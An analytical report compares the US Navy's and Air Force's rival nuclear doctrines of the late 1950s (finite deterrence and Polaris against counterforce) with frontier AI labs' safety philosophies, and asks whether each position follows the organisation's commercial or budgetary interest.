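# Navy and Air Force Nuclear Doctrine as a Model for AI Labs' Safety Philosophies

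## What is being compared, and what would show that a doctrine follows an interest?

A nuclear doctrine is an official account of what nuclear weapons are for, how many a country needs, where it should aim them and when it should fire them. In the late 1950s the US Navy and Air Force held rival doctrines. The Navy argued that a limited force of missiles hidden in submarines, able to hit a fixed list of Soviet cities and control centres, was enough to deter an attack. Its officers called this finite deterrence. The Air Force argued for counterforce, a strategy that needed a much larger force to aim at Soviet weapons. The Navy was building the submarines, while the Air Force had the bombers and wanted more land-based missiles.

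The companies that build the most capable AI models now disagree about safety in a way that looks like the Navy and Air Force's dispute over nuclear doctrine. Each company has a stated view of what makes AI dangerous and how a developer should release it, and each view seems to recommend roughly what the company already sells. A belief can come to match an interest in several ways, some of them innocent, so the match alone doesn't show that the views are sales talk. The nuclear case helps distinguish these ways because much of the record is now open, including what the admirals wrote to one another in private.

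### Deterrence and the shared budget

Deterrence means persuading an enemy not to attack by making the likely harm to them greater than any gain. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation, which works only if enough weapons survive the enemy's first strike. In an interview with the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani calls this ability to retaliate a secure second strike. A country with 100 missiles at sea that no one can find may well deter an attack better than one with 500 bombers at twenty airfields that its enemy has mapped.

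But the services disagreed about questions that survival does not settle. These included how much retaliation is enough and what the remaining weapons should hit if deterrence failed. Another was whether anyone would believe a threat to destroy Soviet cities over an attack on West Germany, since carrying it out would invite the destruction of American cities.

Their budgets also depended on the answers. The Air Force separated from the Army in 1947, and from then on three services drew on one defence budget. According to Air Force Magazine's *The Establishment* (1957), which adapts the Air Force's own official history, competition for funds sharpened the quarrels over missions. Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, conceded in 1949 that the services disagreed "primarily over the apportionment of funds". In April of that year Johnson had cancelled the Navy's $188 million supercarrier, and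 by October admirals were telling Congress that the Air Force's B-36 bomber was a mistake. The U.S. Naval Institute (1962) gives much the same account from the Navy's side, saying that the services had managed their differences until the budget tightened. Since sources from both sides agree that competition for money made the dispute worse, they are probably right about that.

The services received similar amounts of new spending authority for fiscal 1950, with $4.2 billion for the Army, $4.1 billion for the Navy and $4.7 billion for the Air Force. By fiscal 1957 the amounts were $7.8 billion, $10.4 billion and $17.7 billion, so the Air Force had almost half of the three-way total. The Heritage Foundation's *Carving Up the Defense Budget* (2021) puts the average shares for 1954 to 1964 at 43 percent for the Air Force, 29 for the Navy and 26 for the Army, and attributes the Air Force's lead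 to its standing as the service most responsible for nuclear deterrence. According to the official history from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, President Eisenhower's military policy, the New Look, put nuclear striking power ahead of conventional forces, partly to save money. The service with the nuclear mission therefore had the strongest claim on the budget, and a new weapon was a way to claim that mission. This meant that a theory of deterrence also implied which service should get the money, whether or not its author cared.

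People outside the services noticed the overlap. Time's *Vast Funds Are Spread Too Thin* reported that Polaris, the Navy's submarine missile, fitted the same general specifications as the Air Force's land-based Minuteman, and that by Pentagon estimates a combined programme could save $1.5 billion, but both programmes continued. *How Much is Enough?* (Burr, 2009), a collection of declassified documents, describes an exchange in early 1960 between defence officials and Eisenhower's budget director, Maurice Stans. Stans had heard that Polaris could destroy 232 targets, enough to destroy all of Russia, and he asked why the country also needed other long-range missiles, overseas bases and the bombers of the Strategic Air Command (SAC). He reported being told that this was "someone else's problem".

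Eisenhower, a retired general, lost confidence in defence chiefs who came to him with proposals for $6 billion to $10 billion more, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. In 1960 the Wall Street Journal canvassed 300 people around the country. Time reported that most of them trusted the President's military judgement and regarded his generals as "incurable pleaders" for their own services.

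Experience could not settle the argument, because nobody has ever fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, and when deterrence works there is nothing to observe. Each year without a Soviet attack was consistent with both the Navy's belief that a small hidden force would be enough to deter one and the Air Force's belief that a large force was preventing one. The size of the threat was also uncertain. Burr writes that Eisenhower worried about building too much but backed both Polaris and a large Minuteman force because he was unsure what the Soviets had. Officers argued from studies and assumptions instead, and with so little evidence, their service's interests could easily shape their conclusions.

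### Frontier labs and their safety philosophies

CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from a Washington think tank, defines frontier AI as the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near that level. These labs can earn money in four markets: businesses, consumers, governments, and their own operations, where a better model might, for example, target ads more accurately. OpenAI sells subscriptions to its ChatGPT assistant and charges developers for access to its models. Anthropic sells its Claude models largely to businesses. Google and Meta still earn most of their money from advertising and use their models in their own products.

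Some of these markets reward caution more than others. CNAS expects businesses and governments to be more risk-averse buyers than consumers, who often cannot judge a product's risks. Some of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product. Internal use is the hardest for outsiders to see. A lab that sells to risk-averse businesses may therefore profit from caution, while a lab with a mass audience may earn more by reaching more people. These differences allow some rough predictions about what each lab will say.

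Three safety philosophies matter most here. Iterative deployment, associated with OpenAI, is the view that releasing successive models to the public teaches developers and society how to make them safe. Responsible scaling, associated with Anthropic, is the view that developers should strengthen safeguards as measured capability increases, under a published policy. The case for open weights, which Meta made for its Llama models, is that AI is safer when anyone can run, study and change a model's trained parameters, even though the developer can never recall them.

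The parallel with the services has limits. The Navy and the Air Force answered to one President and drew on one budget, so a dollar for Minuteman was, more or less, a dollar that Polaris could not have. The Navy could therefore gain from finite deterrence only if someone cut back the Air Force. Labs have no common funder and their market can grow, so a lab can gain from its safety philosophy by attracting customers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the labs as rivals for a commercial prize who share a single hazard, since a catastrophe that begins at any one of them destroys what they all have at stake. The services shared a hazard too, because a war that SAC set off by mistake would have killed sailors' families as well as airmen's.

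Labs also get more evidence than the generals did, because they release models and see what goes wrong. This helps with ordinary failures, but the philosophies differ most over the largest dangers, and with those the labs have about as little experience as the Pentagon had in 1959.

### Miles's law and the meaning of tracking

The suspicion that positions follow interests is usually called Miles's law: "where you stand depends on where you sit." Rufus Miles, a supervisor in the federal Bureau of the Budget in the late 1940s, offered the remark to his subordinates as a rule about government agencies. *Bureaucratic Rigidity, Miles' Law, and Military Innovation* (Fay 2016) applies it to the Pentagon, where officers' posts shape their views of new weapons.

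Political scientists made the remark into a theory. The bureaucratic politics approach holds that government decisions come out of bargaining among officials who each represent an organisation, and *The Bureaucratic Politics Approach* calls Miles's law its "golden rule". Martin Hollis and Steve Smith objected that this turns officials into "mere puppets". But the theory's founders, Graham Allison and Morton Halperin, allowed that personal interests and an official's idea of the job also count, as E-International Relations' *Allison’s Slow “Waltz” with Structure in Foreign Policy Analysis* points out. An official may sincerely think a decision serves the country while it serves the department, so Miles's law, read this way, doesn't imply that officials are lying.

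Harrison (2025), in *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?*, applied the idea to AI companies, claiming that one can "trace a line directly" between each large company's stance on AI safety and its finances. Harrison argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft favoured closed models because control helps them sell computing power, and that Meta favoured open ones because its real business was Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. The essay's only evidence is this match between stances and finances. Harrison is also a venture capitalist whose firm backs younger companies, so Miles's law could apply to the essay too.

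Academic writers have often compared AI with nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and found four themes: the early control of a new technology, strategy between states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. None of these covers rivalry between one country's armed services. The closest work is probably *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), which compares the risk thresholds that AI labs favour with those of Cold War nuclear risk analysis. No published work appears to compare the services' doctrines with the labs' safety philosophies, so this report joins the two literatures. Hatz argues that nuclear comparisons can be useful without close resemblance, because they supply concepts and show what will not transfer. This comparison needs the concept of tracking.

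A position tracks an interest when knowing the organisation's product or weapon lets one predict the position, whatever the organisation's motive and whether or not the position is true. Matching positions to organisations correctly is only weak evidence of this when there are so few to match. Two doctrines can pair with two services in only two ways, so a blind guess would be right half the time. With three philosophies and three kinds of lab, the chance is one in six. The analyst must also describe the product before looking at the position. OpenAI sells to consumers, businesses and governments, and an analyst who chooses among these afterwards can make almost any philosophy look profitable.

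Suppose the match is real. Four different causes could have produced it.

The cynical explanation is advocacy. People know which conclusion brings in money, and they either argue for it knowingly or convince themselves it is true. The two look the same to an outsider. If advocacy is the cause, a listener should give the argument less weight.

Selection can produce agreement within an organisation even when everyone in it is sincere. A young officer who thinks aircraft carriers are obsolete does not join naval aviation, or does not rise in it. A researcher who thinks it reckless to publish model weights avoids labs that publish them. Air Force Magazine credits the Navy of 1949 with a "sincere belief" in carrier aviation, but also judges that the Navy's real concern was the budget. Both can be true. Because of selection, agreement among a thousand officers is weaker evidence than agreement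 among a thousand people who formed their opinions independently.

People may also favour their own technology because they know best what it can do. When the Air Force questioned whether Polaris submarines could stay on alert and receive messages under water, the Navy was better placed to know. If that expertise is why the Navy liked Polaris, an outsider should give its view more weight. But the Navy also had the most to gain from a reassuring answer.

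The belief may also come first and lead people to choose the product. In Burr's account, Admiral Arleigh Burke, the Chief of Naval Operations, started Polaris in the mid-1950s because he wanted the country to depend less on vulnerable fixed bases such as SAC's. The Navy had been fighting SAC for money since before the Korean War, so an older interest may lie behind Burke's belief, but the missile alone cannot explain it.

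### Four tests

The same four tests apply to the services and to the labs:

- FIT: does the position favour the organisation's own product?
- CHANGE: does the position move when the product does?
- COST: does the organisation hold the position when it is expensive?
- OUTSIDERS: do people without the stake reach the same view?

These tests can narrow down why an organization holds a position, but they can't show that the position is false. Polaris served the Navy's budget, yet years later The Heritage Foundation's *Removing the Pentagon's Perverse Budget Incentives* concluded that few would fault it.

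FIT helps least in telling the four causes apart, because all of them produce it. It is informative mainly when it is absent, since a service that argued against its own weapon would be hard to explain by interest.

Change over time is a better test. Advocates should shift quickly when the money shifts. An organisation full of selected believers should shift slowly, as people leave and others arrive. Where the belief came first, the product should change after the belief does. The Air Force once tried a version of this test. In 1959 its Chief of Staff, Thomas White, wanted to find older Navy statements condemning the "inhuman and indiscriminate bombing of cities", to use against a Navy that now proposed to threaten cities. Burr reports that White's assistant could not find any. That is a little odd, because the Air Force's own 1957 history describes Navy leaders telling Congress in 1949 that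 strategic bombing was morally wrong. Even a clear reversal would need careful reading, because an honest strategist may change his mind when a new product changes the facts. In 1949 the Navy had no missile that could survive a first strike at sea, and ten years later it very nearly did.

COST is based on the idea that a claim carries little information when the speaker gives up nothing by making it. Finite deterrence called for fewer bombers and land-based missiles, and the Air Force would have borne most of that loss. The Navy would have been more convincing if it had been willing to give up ships for its doctrine. With the labs, what a company stands to lose can also distort the measurements its position depends on. Anthropic's original policy tied expensive safeguards, or even a pause, to thresholds of model capability. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, one reason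 the company rewrote the policy in February 2026 was that this arrangement had given it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. A lab in that position could keep an expensive rule on paper and avoid the expense through how it interprets the test results.

The OUTSIDERS test is easy to get wrong, because people outside an organisation may have borrowed its ideas or have interests of their own. In January 1959 Gerard Smith, who ran policy planning at the State Department and had no stake in selling submarines, proposed threatening a "finite" list of Soviet targets. Burr wonders whether Smith thought of the word himself or had come across the prize essay in which a naval officer, Paul Backus, coined "finite deterrence". If Smith borrowed the idea, his support adds little to Backus's. He also had diplomatic reasons for wanting a force that would alarm allies less. Similarly,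 the 11 other companies that, by Williams and Freund's count, have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's are outsiders to Anthropic, but they too sell AI. The ideal witness would gain nothing either way, understand the technology, and have reached a view before hearing the organisation's argument. Few people meet all three conditions, since most of those who understand a new weapon or AI model work for the organisation that builds it.

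## What did the Navy argue for Polaris, and how did the argument fit the missile?

Naval officers worked out finite deterrence in papers they wrote for one another between 1957 and 1961, most of them secret. Rear Admiral Roy Johnson, who ran the Navy's office for long-range objectives, circulated the first full version in December 1957. It was titled *Adaptation of the National Military Posture to the era of Nuclear Parity* and was a draft of the position he thought the Navy should take. Two months earlier, the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America.

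The same office had been thinking about what to do with Polaris. In October, in the U.S. Navy's *Preliminary Views on POLARIS in Relation to Recent Events* (1957), its staff told Burke that they had spent much of the past two weeks discussing "appropriate Navy exploitation of POLARIS". So the people who wrote the doctrine already had the weapon in mind. Some of the reasoning is older than Sputnik, though not older than the missile. Burr quotes Admiral Ruthven Libby, who argued in January 1957 that moving the retaliatory force out to sea would remove the Soviet military's reason to attack the continental United States. When a colleague objected, Libby replied that the Navy did not need the missile so much as "the IRBM needs the Navy". (An IRBM is an intermediate-range ballistic missile.)

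### Why a few weapons might be enough

Johnson's analysts counted only the weapons that would arrive after a Soviet first strike, and they wanted the "assured delivery of rather few weapons". Burr reports their estimate that ten delivered weapons would cause a quarter as many casualties as a hundred. On average, each of the first ten would therefore cause three times as many casualties as each of the next ninety, presumably because an attacker hits the largest cities first.

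Johnson therefore declined to set a size for the force. He thought it better to be certain of delivering a tenth of the existing capability, or even a hundredth, than to have a larger force that a surprise attack might destroy on the ground.

The casualty figures show that each extra weapon adds fewer casualties, but not how many weapons are enough, because that depends on what Soviet leaders would have been willing to lose. In the U.S. Navy's *Airborne Alert* (1960), a newsletter to his admirals, Burke wrote that not even the Kremlin would deliberately invite a single 500-kiloton warhead over Moscow. By his figures, that warhead would be nearly forty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Others had pointed out that the Soviet Union survived millions of deaths in the Second World War, but Burke replied that those deaths came over many months rather than a few hours. His answer is sensible,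 but it is a guess about how governments behave, and the rest of the doctrine depends on it.

Johnson also concluded that if both sides had forces that could survive a surprise attack, neither would gain by striking first. He called this a stable stalemate, and he thought it desirable for the Soviet Union to get a survivable force too. Self-interest explains this part of the argument least well, because the Navy was also responsible for hunting Soviet submarines. Even so, a few months later the Navy asked for both a faster Polaris program and more anti-submarine money in the same budget request.

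Johnson also concluded that a nuclear stalemate would not deter small wars, so the country needed stronger conventional forces. His study had begun as an attempt to reconcile the priority given to nuclear retaliation with the need to fight such wars. The reasoning is respectable, and Burke later supported it by counting 18 limited wars since 1945 and no general one. It also suited the Navy, since Johnson's list of what the country should buy included "improved aircraft carriers" along with airborne troops, Marines and transport. Under this doctrine the Navy would get the main nuclear weapon, and some of the money saved on bombers could go to its carriers.

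### What was finite about it

The argument took its name from Backus's prize essay, which according to Burr appeared in the Naval Institute's journal *Proceedings* in March 1959 as "Finite Deterrence, Controlled Retaliation". Hanson Baldwin had already written of a "finite" deterrent in the New York Times on 1 February. RAND, the Air Force's own research contractor, soon set out to refute the theory in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, which described it as "very widely held and influential".

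Burke adopted the term in the U.S. Navy's *Views on Adequacy of U.S. Deterrent/Retaliatory Forces* (1959), a 4 March memorandum to all his admirals. "Finite" described the list of targets, which was supposed to determine the size of the force. Burke wanted to aim at the control structure of the Soviet government and Communist Party, and at the industry behind Soviet power. These targets were countable, and their number would not grow much from year to year.

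Military targets had no such limit, because the Soviets could always build another launcher, or a dummy, and the United States would need more weapons to cover it. Burke also thought that a retaliatory strike on launchers would mostly hit empty ones, because the Soviets would already have fired their missiles. Counterforce would therefore work only for a country that struck first, and that country would need nearly perfect knowledge of where the enemy's weapons were, which Burke did not believe the United States would have.

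The point about empty launchers is the weakest step in this argument because it assumes that the Soviets would fire everything at once. An enemy who held some weapons back would leave targets worth hitting. Burke partly admitted this when he wrote that, until both sides had enough hidden or mobile missiles, the list should also include the airfields from which Soviet bombers could fly a second mission against North America. His finite list would therefore have contained some counterforce targets for at least a few years.

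### Invulnerability and time to think

Burke thought the best thing about a submarine was that it allowed a president to wait. He gave his reasoning in the March memorandum and again in the February 1960 newsletter.

When both sides have ballistic missiles, a government will sometimes have signs of an attack but no proof. If its missiles are at known sites, it may lose them by waiting, or start a war by launching on a false alarm. This is the hair trigger that worried him. If the missiles are at sea where the enemy can't find them, the government risks very little by waiting until it knows what has happened.

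Burke distinguished two kinds of war under discussion in Washington. A country starts a preventive war at a time of its own choosing because it thinks war serves its interests, and a pre-emptive war because it believes the enemy is about to strike. Burke thought pre-emption required better intelligence than any nation had ever had. He also thought a country that planned to pre-empt would buy weapons useful only for striking first, and so risk "initiating a war which would not otherwise occur". Some officers preferred the phrase "exercising the initiative", which Burke told his admirals was a gentler name for pre-emptive war.

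The argument is strong against land-based missiles, which nobody could recall after launch, but weaker against bombers. The Air Force pointed out that a B-52 could take off on a warning and turn back if the warning was false.

Burke saw Polaris as a means of coercion as well as a way to avoid war. He told retired admirals in July 1958, in the U.S. Navy's *Summary of Major Strategic Considerations for the 1960-70 Era* (1958), that "nobody wins a suicide pact" and that superiority in an unlimited war no longer meant being able to win it. But the same letter, as Burr quotes it, says that time to think would allow gradual retaliation and even "political coercion, if we like". A president whose force could survive an attack could destroy one target, stop, and make demands.

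He explained in the U.S. Navy newsletter that only the system as a whole deserved the word "invulnerable", because an enemy might sink any one submarine but could not sink all of them at once. He admitted that the distinction was a fine one, and said he made it "in view of the care with which other agencies go over our statements".

That remark affects how much the newsletters can prove. Most of what Burke wrote in them was secret, so they should be closer to his real opinions than his speeches were. But the Naval History and Heritage Command describes the monthly "flag officers' dope" as a way to "spread the word", and he also used it to hand out talking points. In March 1958 he warned his admirals to make no "wild claims" for a missile that nobody had yet tested as a complete system. He also told them not to say that the Navy wanted the nation to rely on a single deterrent. Burke seems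 to have believed the argument while also managing how it was presented.

### How many boats?

Stans's question about Polaris arose from a Navy calculation. Burr dates the exchange to early 1960, but the National Security Council official who recorded it then was quoting notes of a Council meeting on 18 August 1959. Stans told the meeting he had learned in a two-and-a-half-hour briefing that the Navy eventually wanted 45 submarines, with 29 deployed at all times. That force could destroy the 232 targets, and it would cost $7 billion to $8 billion to build and $350 million a year to run.

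Each boat carried 16 missiles, so 45 boats carried 720, and about one in three had to reach a target. But the Navy could not rely on boats in port or on their way to a patrol area, so it is fairer to count only the 29 boats deployed at sea. Those carried 464 missiles, and exactly half of them, 232, had to reach a target.

Later figures for the share of boats on patrol differ a little. The U.S. Navy Special Projects Office's *A Comparison of the Polaris and Hardened and Dispersed Minuteman Weapons Systems* (1961), from the office that built Polaris, assumed that 62 percent would be on station. *Admiral's Confidence In Polaris Fleet*, a newspaper report of 1969, gives the share in practice as 50 percent and the missiles' reliability in test firings as 85 to 95 percent. Here is what each share would mean for a fleet of 45 boats:

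| Boats at sea | Missiles at sea | Share that must succeed to destroy 232 targets |
|---|---|---|
| All 45 | 720 | 32% |
| 62 percent, the U.S. Navy Special Projects Office assumption | 446 | 52% |
| 29 boats, the figure Stans heard | 464 | 50% |
| 50 percent, the share reported in 1969 | 360 | 64% |

Even in the worst of these cases, missiles as reliable as those of 1969 would have left a margin if Soviet defences did not stop many of them. The Navy exaggerated what its fleet could do only slightly, if at all.

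The number 232 is harder to justify. Johnson thought that ten delivered weapons would be a major disaster, and Burke thought that one over Moscow would probably deter. Two submarines carry 32 missiles, so if the doctrine was right, a much smaller fleet than 45 boats might have been enough. Nothing in the doctrine explains why the list should stop at 232 rather than 50. With 16 missiles per boat and two missiles per target, each boat covers eight targets, and 29 boats cover exactly 232. If planners had drawn up the list without thinking about boats, there would have been only a one-in-eight chance that the number of targets was a multiple of eight. The Navy may therefore have started from the fleet it hoped to build and worked out how many targets that fleet could cover. This is an inference from one number, but it fits Stans's report, which presented the briefing as an account of what the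 force could do.

In March 1959 Burke had written that the country should spread its retaliatory power over several systems, so that a Soviet breakthrough against one would not defeat them all. This gave the Navy a better answer for Stans than that the other weapons were someone else's responsibility.

In practice Burke wanted the other systems to be small. In a December newsletter, the U.S. Navy's *Trends and Feelings on Future Army, Navy and Air Force Programs* (1960), he reported that the Navy had advised canceling Skybolt, a missile for launch from bombers, and giving no money to the B-70, a new bomber. The Navy also advised buying no Titan missiles after 1963, canceling as many of the last six Atlas squadrons as was economical, and withholding the next year's Minuteman money until the Air Force supplied full data on costs and plans. The newsletter recommended going ahead with Polaris.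 Burke suggested that a small version of the next Polaris missile could serve on land as well as at sea, although he thought it too early to say whether anyone needed one. He had objected to land-based missiles because they would draw Soviet fire, so the Navy's self-interest explains this suggestion more easily than its doctrine does.

### Why the missile suited cities and not silos

Stans could also have heard a technical answer. Polaris could not do everything SAC wanted because it was too inaccurate to reliably destroy a missile silo.

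The standard estimate uses two distances. The lethal radius, R, is how close a warhead must land to destroy its target. The circular error probable, or CEP, is the radius of the circle around the aiming point within which half the shots land. If the misses scatter evenly in all directions in the usual bell-shaped way, the chance that one warhead destroys the target is

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

When R equals the CEP, P is one half, as the definition of CEP requires. The formula treats a target as destroyed inside the lethal radius and unharmed outside it, a simplification that is good enough here.

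In an illustrative case, a missile with a CEP of 1 mile has about a 16 percent chance of destroying a silo if the warhead must land within half a mile of it. Against a city, where the same warhead wrecks ordinary buildings out to 3 miles, the chance is over 99 percent. A commander who wanted a 90 percent chance of destroying the silo would need to fire 14 missiles, nearly all that a Polaris submarine carried.

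The lethal radius R grows only with the cube root of the explosive yield, so doubling R takes eight times the yield. Halving the CEP has the same effect on P as doubling R. Accuracy therefore matters more than yield for destroying silos, and this put a missile fired from a moving submarine at a disadvantage, because the crew had to work out their own position before they could aim.

The real Polaris was close to the illustration. The first version carried a warhead of about 600 kilotons, and the last, the A-3, had a published CEP of about 3,000 feet, or half a nautical mile. The Special Projects Office estimated that a silo able to withstand a blast pressure of 200 pounds per square inch would have a 38 percent chance of surviving a 10-megaton warhead with a CEP of 0.75 nautical miles. That implies a lethal radius of about 0.9 nautical miles. For a 600-kiloton warhead, the radius shrinks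 to about 0.35 nautical miles, so the chance of destroying the silo would be roughly 30 percent with the A-3's accuracy and 8 percent with a CEP of one nautical mile.

So the Navy argued that the country did not need to hit the targets that Polaris could not hit. This is the closest fit between argument and weapon in these papers, but it doesn't show which came first. Burke opposed targeting silos because the Americans would not know where the silos were and many would be empty. Both reasons would have applied even to a perfectly accurate missile.

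The Navy used the same mathematics against Minuteman. The Soviets had large warheads and could learn where American silos were, so Burke expected hardening to stop protecting the silos as Soviet accuracy improved. In January 1961 the U.S. Navy Special Projects Office turned this argument into a cost comparison, which put Polaris at $1.03 million per missile per year and Minuteman at $1.24 million. Only 62 percent of Polaris missiles would be on station, so each one ready to fire cost about $1.66 million per year. Minuteman was therefore cheaper per ready missile unless the Soviets attacked it, so the comparison depended on how many silos would survive.

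The office's own figures do not support its conclusion that Polaris was the better buy as soon as the Soviets could aim one missile at every fourth silo. If 38 percent of the silos hit survive, such an attack leaves about 85 percent of the Minuteman force, at $1.47 million per surviving missile, which is still less than Polaris costs. Polaris becomes the better buy only when the Soviets can hit about two silos in five, or one in two if the silos are built to the harder standard that the Air Force planned. With one Soviet missile for every silo, Polaris is about twice as good a buy as Minuteman in the weaker silos, as the office said.

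Other choices in the study favoured Polaris too. The office assumed that every submarine at sea would survive. It used the Navy's experience with Polaris to price Minuteman missiles at an average of $2.2 million, though the Air Force expected the hundredth missile to cost $1.1 million. Halving the Navy's figure would by itself have made Minuteman cheaper per year than Polaris. The office had some reason to doubt the Air Force's figure, because the Air Force's estimate of the cost of setting up each Minuteman had risen by 90 percent in a year. Still, its analysts resolved nearly every uncertainty in favour of the weapon their own office was building.

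### The moral objection

Finite deterrence was a plan to destroy cities, so it threatened to kill enormous numbers of civilians for what their government had done. Burr notes that it conflicted with the laws of war, but adds that the actual U.S. war plan had the same problem because it also included urban and industrial targets.

In the March 1959 U.S. Navy memorandum, Burke wrote that "The objective is not the people", and that the targets were the control structure and the industry that people operated. He conceded that destroying these meant "killing a lot of people", but argued that counterforce would kill more. To destroy hardened military targets, SAC would explode large weapons at ground level, where they throw up earth and spread radioactive fallout over great distances. Weapons aimed at ministries and factories could explode in the air, which damages a wider area for a given yield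 and produces much less fallout. Attacking these targets would also use fewer weapons.

Burke's reply is persuasive against SAC's plans, because SAC meant to strike hundreds of military targets with high-yield weapons and to hit cities as well. But he gave no casualty figures, and his reply would be much weaker against a plan that used small weapons on remote bases and spared the cities.

The claim that people were not the objective is less convincing. Johnson's 1957 report, which Burke's memorandum largely follows, discusses population as a target in its own right. Johnson wrote of a "minimal (population) attack" and warned that, under the worst assumptions, people might be the only target vulnerable enough for a small force to count on. As a guide for planners, he suggested that killing or injuring much more than 30 percent of a city's inhabitants was "militarily wasteful". One possible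 objective was to reach that level in cities that together held two-thirds of the Soviet urban population before turning to other targets.

The missile's accuracy also fit the Navy's argument. The Naval Warfare Analysis Group's *Introduction of the Fleet Ballistic Missile into Service* (1957) accepted a CEP of 4 miles for the first version and estimated that, at that accuracy, it would take about 20 one-megaton missiles to destroy half of Moscow's industry. Killing half of the city's people would take far fewer, and accuracy would matter much less.

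## What did the Air Force argue for counterforce, and who won?

Air Force officers thought the country needed more than a threat to Soviet cities, though they did not deny that such a threat would deter. In January 1961 General David Burchinal, the Air Force's deputy director of plans, told the Air War College that finite deterrence was "part of a strategy … not a whole strategy". Burr explains that Burchinal objected that such a force was useful only for retaliation.

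Burchinal was thinking largely about allies. If Soviet divisions entered West Germany and the United States had little except submarines aimed at Soviet cities, the president would probably hold his fire, because the Soviets could destroy New York in return. The Soviets could predict this, and Burchinal called the Navy's doctrine an "open strategic invitation" to such attacks. A president with a counterforce arsenal could begin by destroying most of the weapons that threatened New York, so the Soviets would have more reason to believe he might act.

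He also thought that Soviet leaders would find the loss of their military forces, especially their nuclear forces, harder to accept than any other. Like Burke, he was guessing at what they valued most. He came close to accusing the Navy of defeatism because it denied that the country could have a "war-winning objective" in a general nuclear war.

The argument about allies is much better, but it requires an American strike that destroys nearly all Soviet nuclear weapons, which is hard to achieve. In the West German case, the Soviets have not yet used nuclear weapons, so the American strike would be the first. A few surviving Soviet missiles could still destroy New York, and the president would still face the choice of whether to risk that to defend West Germany.

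### RAND's case against minimum deterrence

Albert Wohlstetter and Henry Rowen wrote RAND's 1959 critique of the Navy's theory, which was also commonly called "minimum" deterrence. Their critique is more careful than Burchinal's speech and less flattering to the Air Force.

Wohlstetter and Rowen first asked how much damage would deter an attack. As they understood it, the theory's supporters wanted to be sure of killing about ten million people, or a quarter of the population of the 135 largest Soviet cities. They replied that the threatened retaliation has to look worse to Soviet leaders than the risk of waiting. In a bad enough crisis, those leaders might think that the United States was about to strike first and kill 150 million people. Attacking first and losing ten million could then look like the better choice.

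This is a good argument against any fixed number, but counterforce creates part of the danger. Soviet leaders would have most reason to fear an American first strike if the United States had built the weapons for one. Wohlstetter and Rowen wrote that any attempt to contain the catastrophe also, "in some degree, invites it". They thought the added risk was tolerable because a competent enemy could still kill 40 or 50 million Americans after an American first strike, and no president would accept that lightly. But a president who would not accept those deaths to strike first would hardly accept them to defend West Germany, so RAND's reassurance undercuts Burchinal's main argument.

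They next objected that retaliation requires not only missiles that survive but also someone with authority who can learn of the attack, decide what to do and get an order through. A president cannot live on a submarine, and the two analysts calculated that keeping a substitute president in the air at all times would take about ten of them, each flying 73 hours a month. They called Polaris "extremely promising", but warned that a submarine might give away its position by firing its first missile, and that an enemy could concentrate on hunting a small fleet.

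They criticized the Air Force just as harshly. They estimated that the missiles the Soviets were expected to have in 1962 could destroy over 97 percent of the bombers on ground alert and over 90 percent of American missiles. But in September 1961 the Pentagon put the Soviet force at only 25 to 50 launchers, far too few for an attack on that scale.

RAND's best argument for counterforce was that deterrence might fail, perhaps by accident. Wohlstetter and Rowen imagined a war in 1963 that the Soviets started through a miscalculation. About 160 million Americans might die if the United States could neither attack Soviet forces nor defend itself. The toll might fall to 60 million if the country had better protection for its missiles and bombers, a modest counterforce capability and sheltered air defences. Wohlstetter and Rowen told readers who saw no difference between the two disasters that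 the difference was "100 million". Fallout shelters might halve the lower toll.

Anyone who thinks war is possible has to take that seriously. But the figure of 100 million lives is for three measures combined, and the two analysts gave no separate figure for counterforce. They also called the counterforce part "modest", so their analysis is weak support for the very large force the Air Force later requested.

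Wohlstetter and Rowen also answered Burke's claim that a retaliatory strike would hit empty launchers. They argued that a sensible attacker would send only part of its force in the first wave, because a larger movement might give the attack away, and would keep some weapons to bargain with. Some Navy writers wanted the United States to hold weapons back for bargaining too, and Wohlstetter and Rowen pointed out that these writers could not also assume the Soviets would fire everything at once.

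### Striking forces and sparing cities

RAND's analysts thought controlled retaliation was the only sound part of the Navy's theory, and they combined it with counterforce. The combination became known as "no cities".

Suppose the Soviets attack American bomber bases. The United States strikes back at Soviet airfields and missile sites, spares most cities, and keeps a well-protected reserve. It then tells the Soviets that their cities will survive only as long as American cities do. The Soviets now have fewer weapons but still have their cities to lose, so they have a reason to stop. Destroying those cities would remove that reason, which is why the doctrine treats cities as hostages.

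Somebody on the other side must also be able to order a ceasefire. Wohlstetter and Rowen therefore wanted to preserve some of the Soviet government's control over its forces. Burke's target list would have destroyed that control. RAND had much the better argument on this point, because a country that destroys the enemy's government at the start of a war may leave nobody with the authority to surrender.

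But the plan required a great deal of both sides. American commanders would have to keep their communications working for days under nuclear attack, though RAND itself doubted that those communications would last through the first hour. The Soviets would have to notice, in the middle of a nuclear war, which targets the Americans had chosen to leave alone, even though many bases were near cities.

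### Why the doctrine suited the Air Force and set no ceiling

Counterforce strikes benefit from accuracy, because a silo survives a near miss, and from speed, because enemy bombers may take off again. Polaris was poor at destroying silos, while bombers could deliver very large weapons and land-based missiles could be aimed from a surveyed site. In December 1960 the Pentagon's Weapons Systems Evaluation Group (WSEG), which analysed weapons for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, judged Minuteman in fixed silos the preferred weapon for striking first. For striking second, it found that both Minuteman and Polaris had advantages. The mobile weapons looked better the larger the Soviet missile force was.

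Counterforce suited bombers less well, because bombers take hours to arrive, and by then the aircraft they were sent to destroy may have gone. RAND warned against tying counterforce too closely to manned bombers, and suggested that larger successors to Atlas and Titan might suit it better than Minuteman. The doctrine gave the Air Force a reason to own a large force but didn't settle which weapons that force should include.

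Counterforce also set no limit on the size of the force. The clearest evidence is the target list in the September 1961 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*. The list had 200 urban and industrial targets for both 1965 and 1967, while the estimate for hardened Soviet missile silos rose from between 200 and 500 to between 400 and 1,100.

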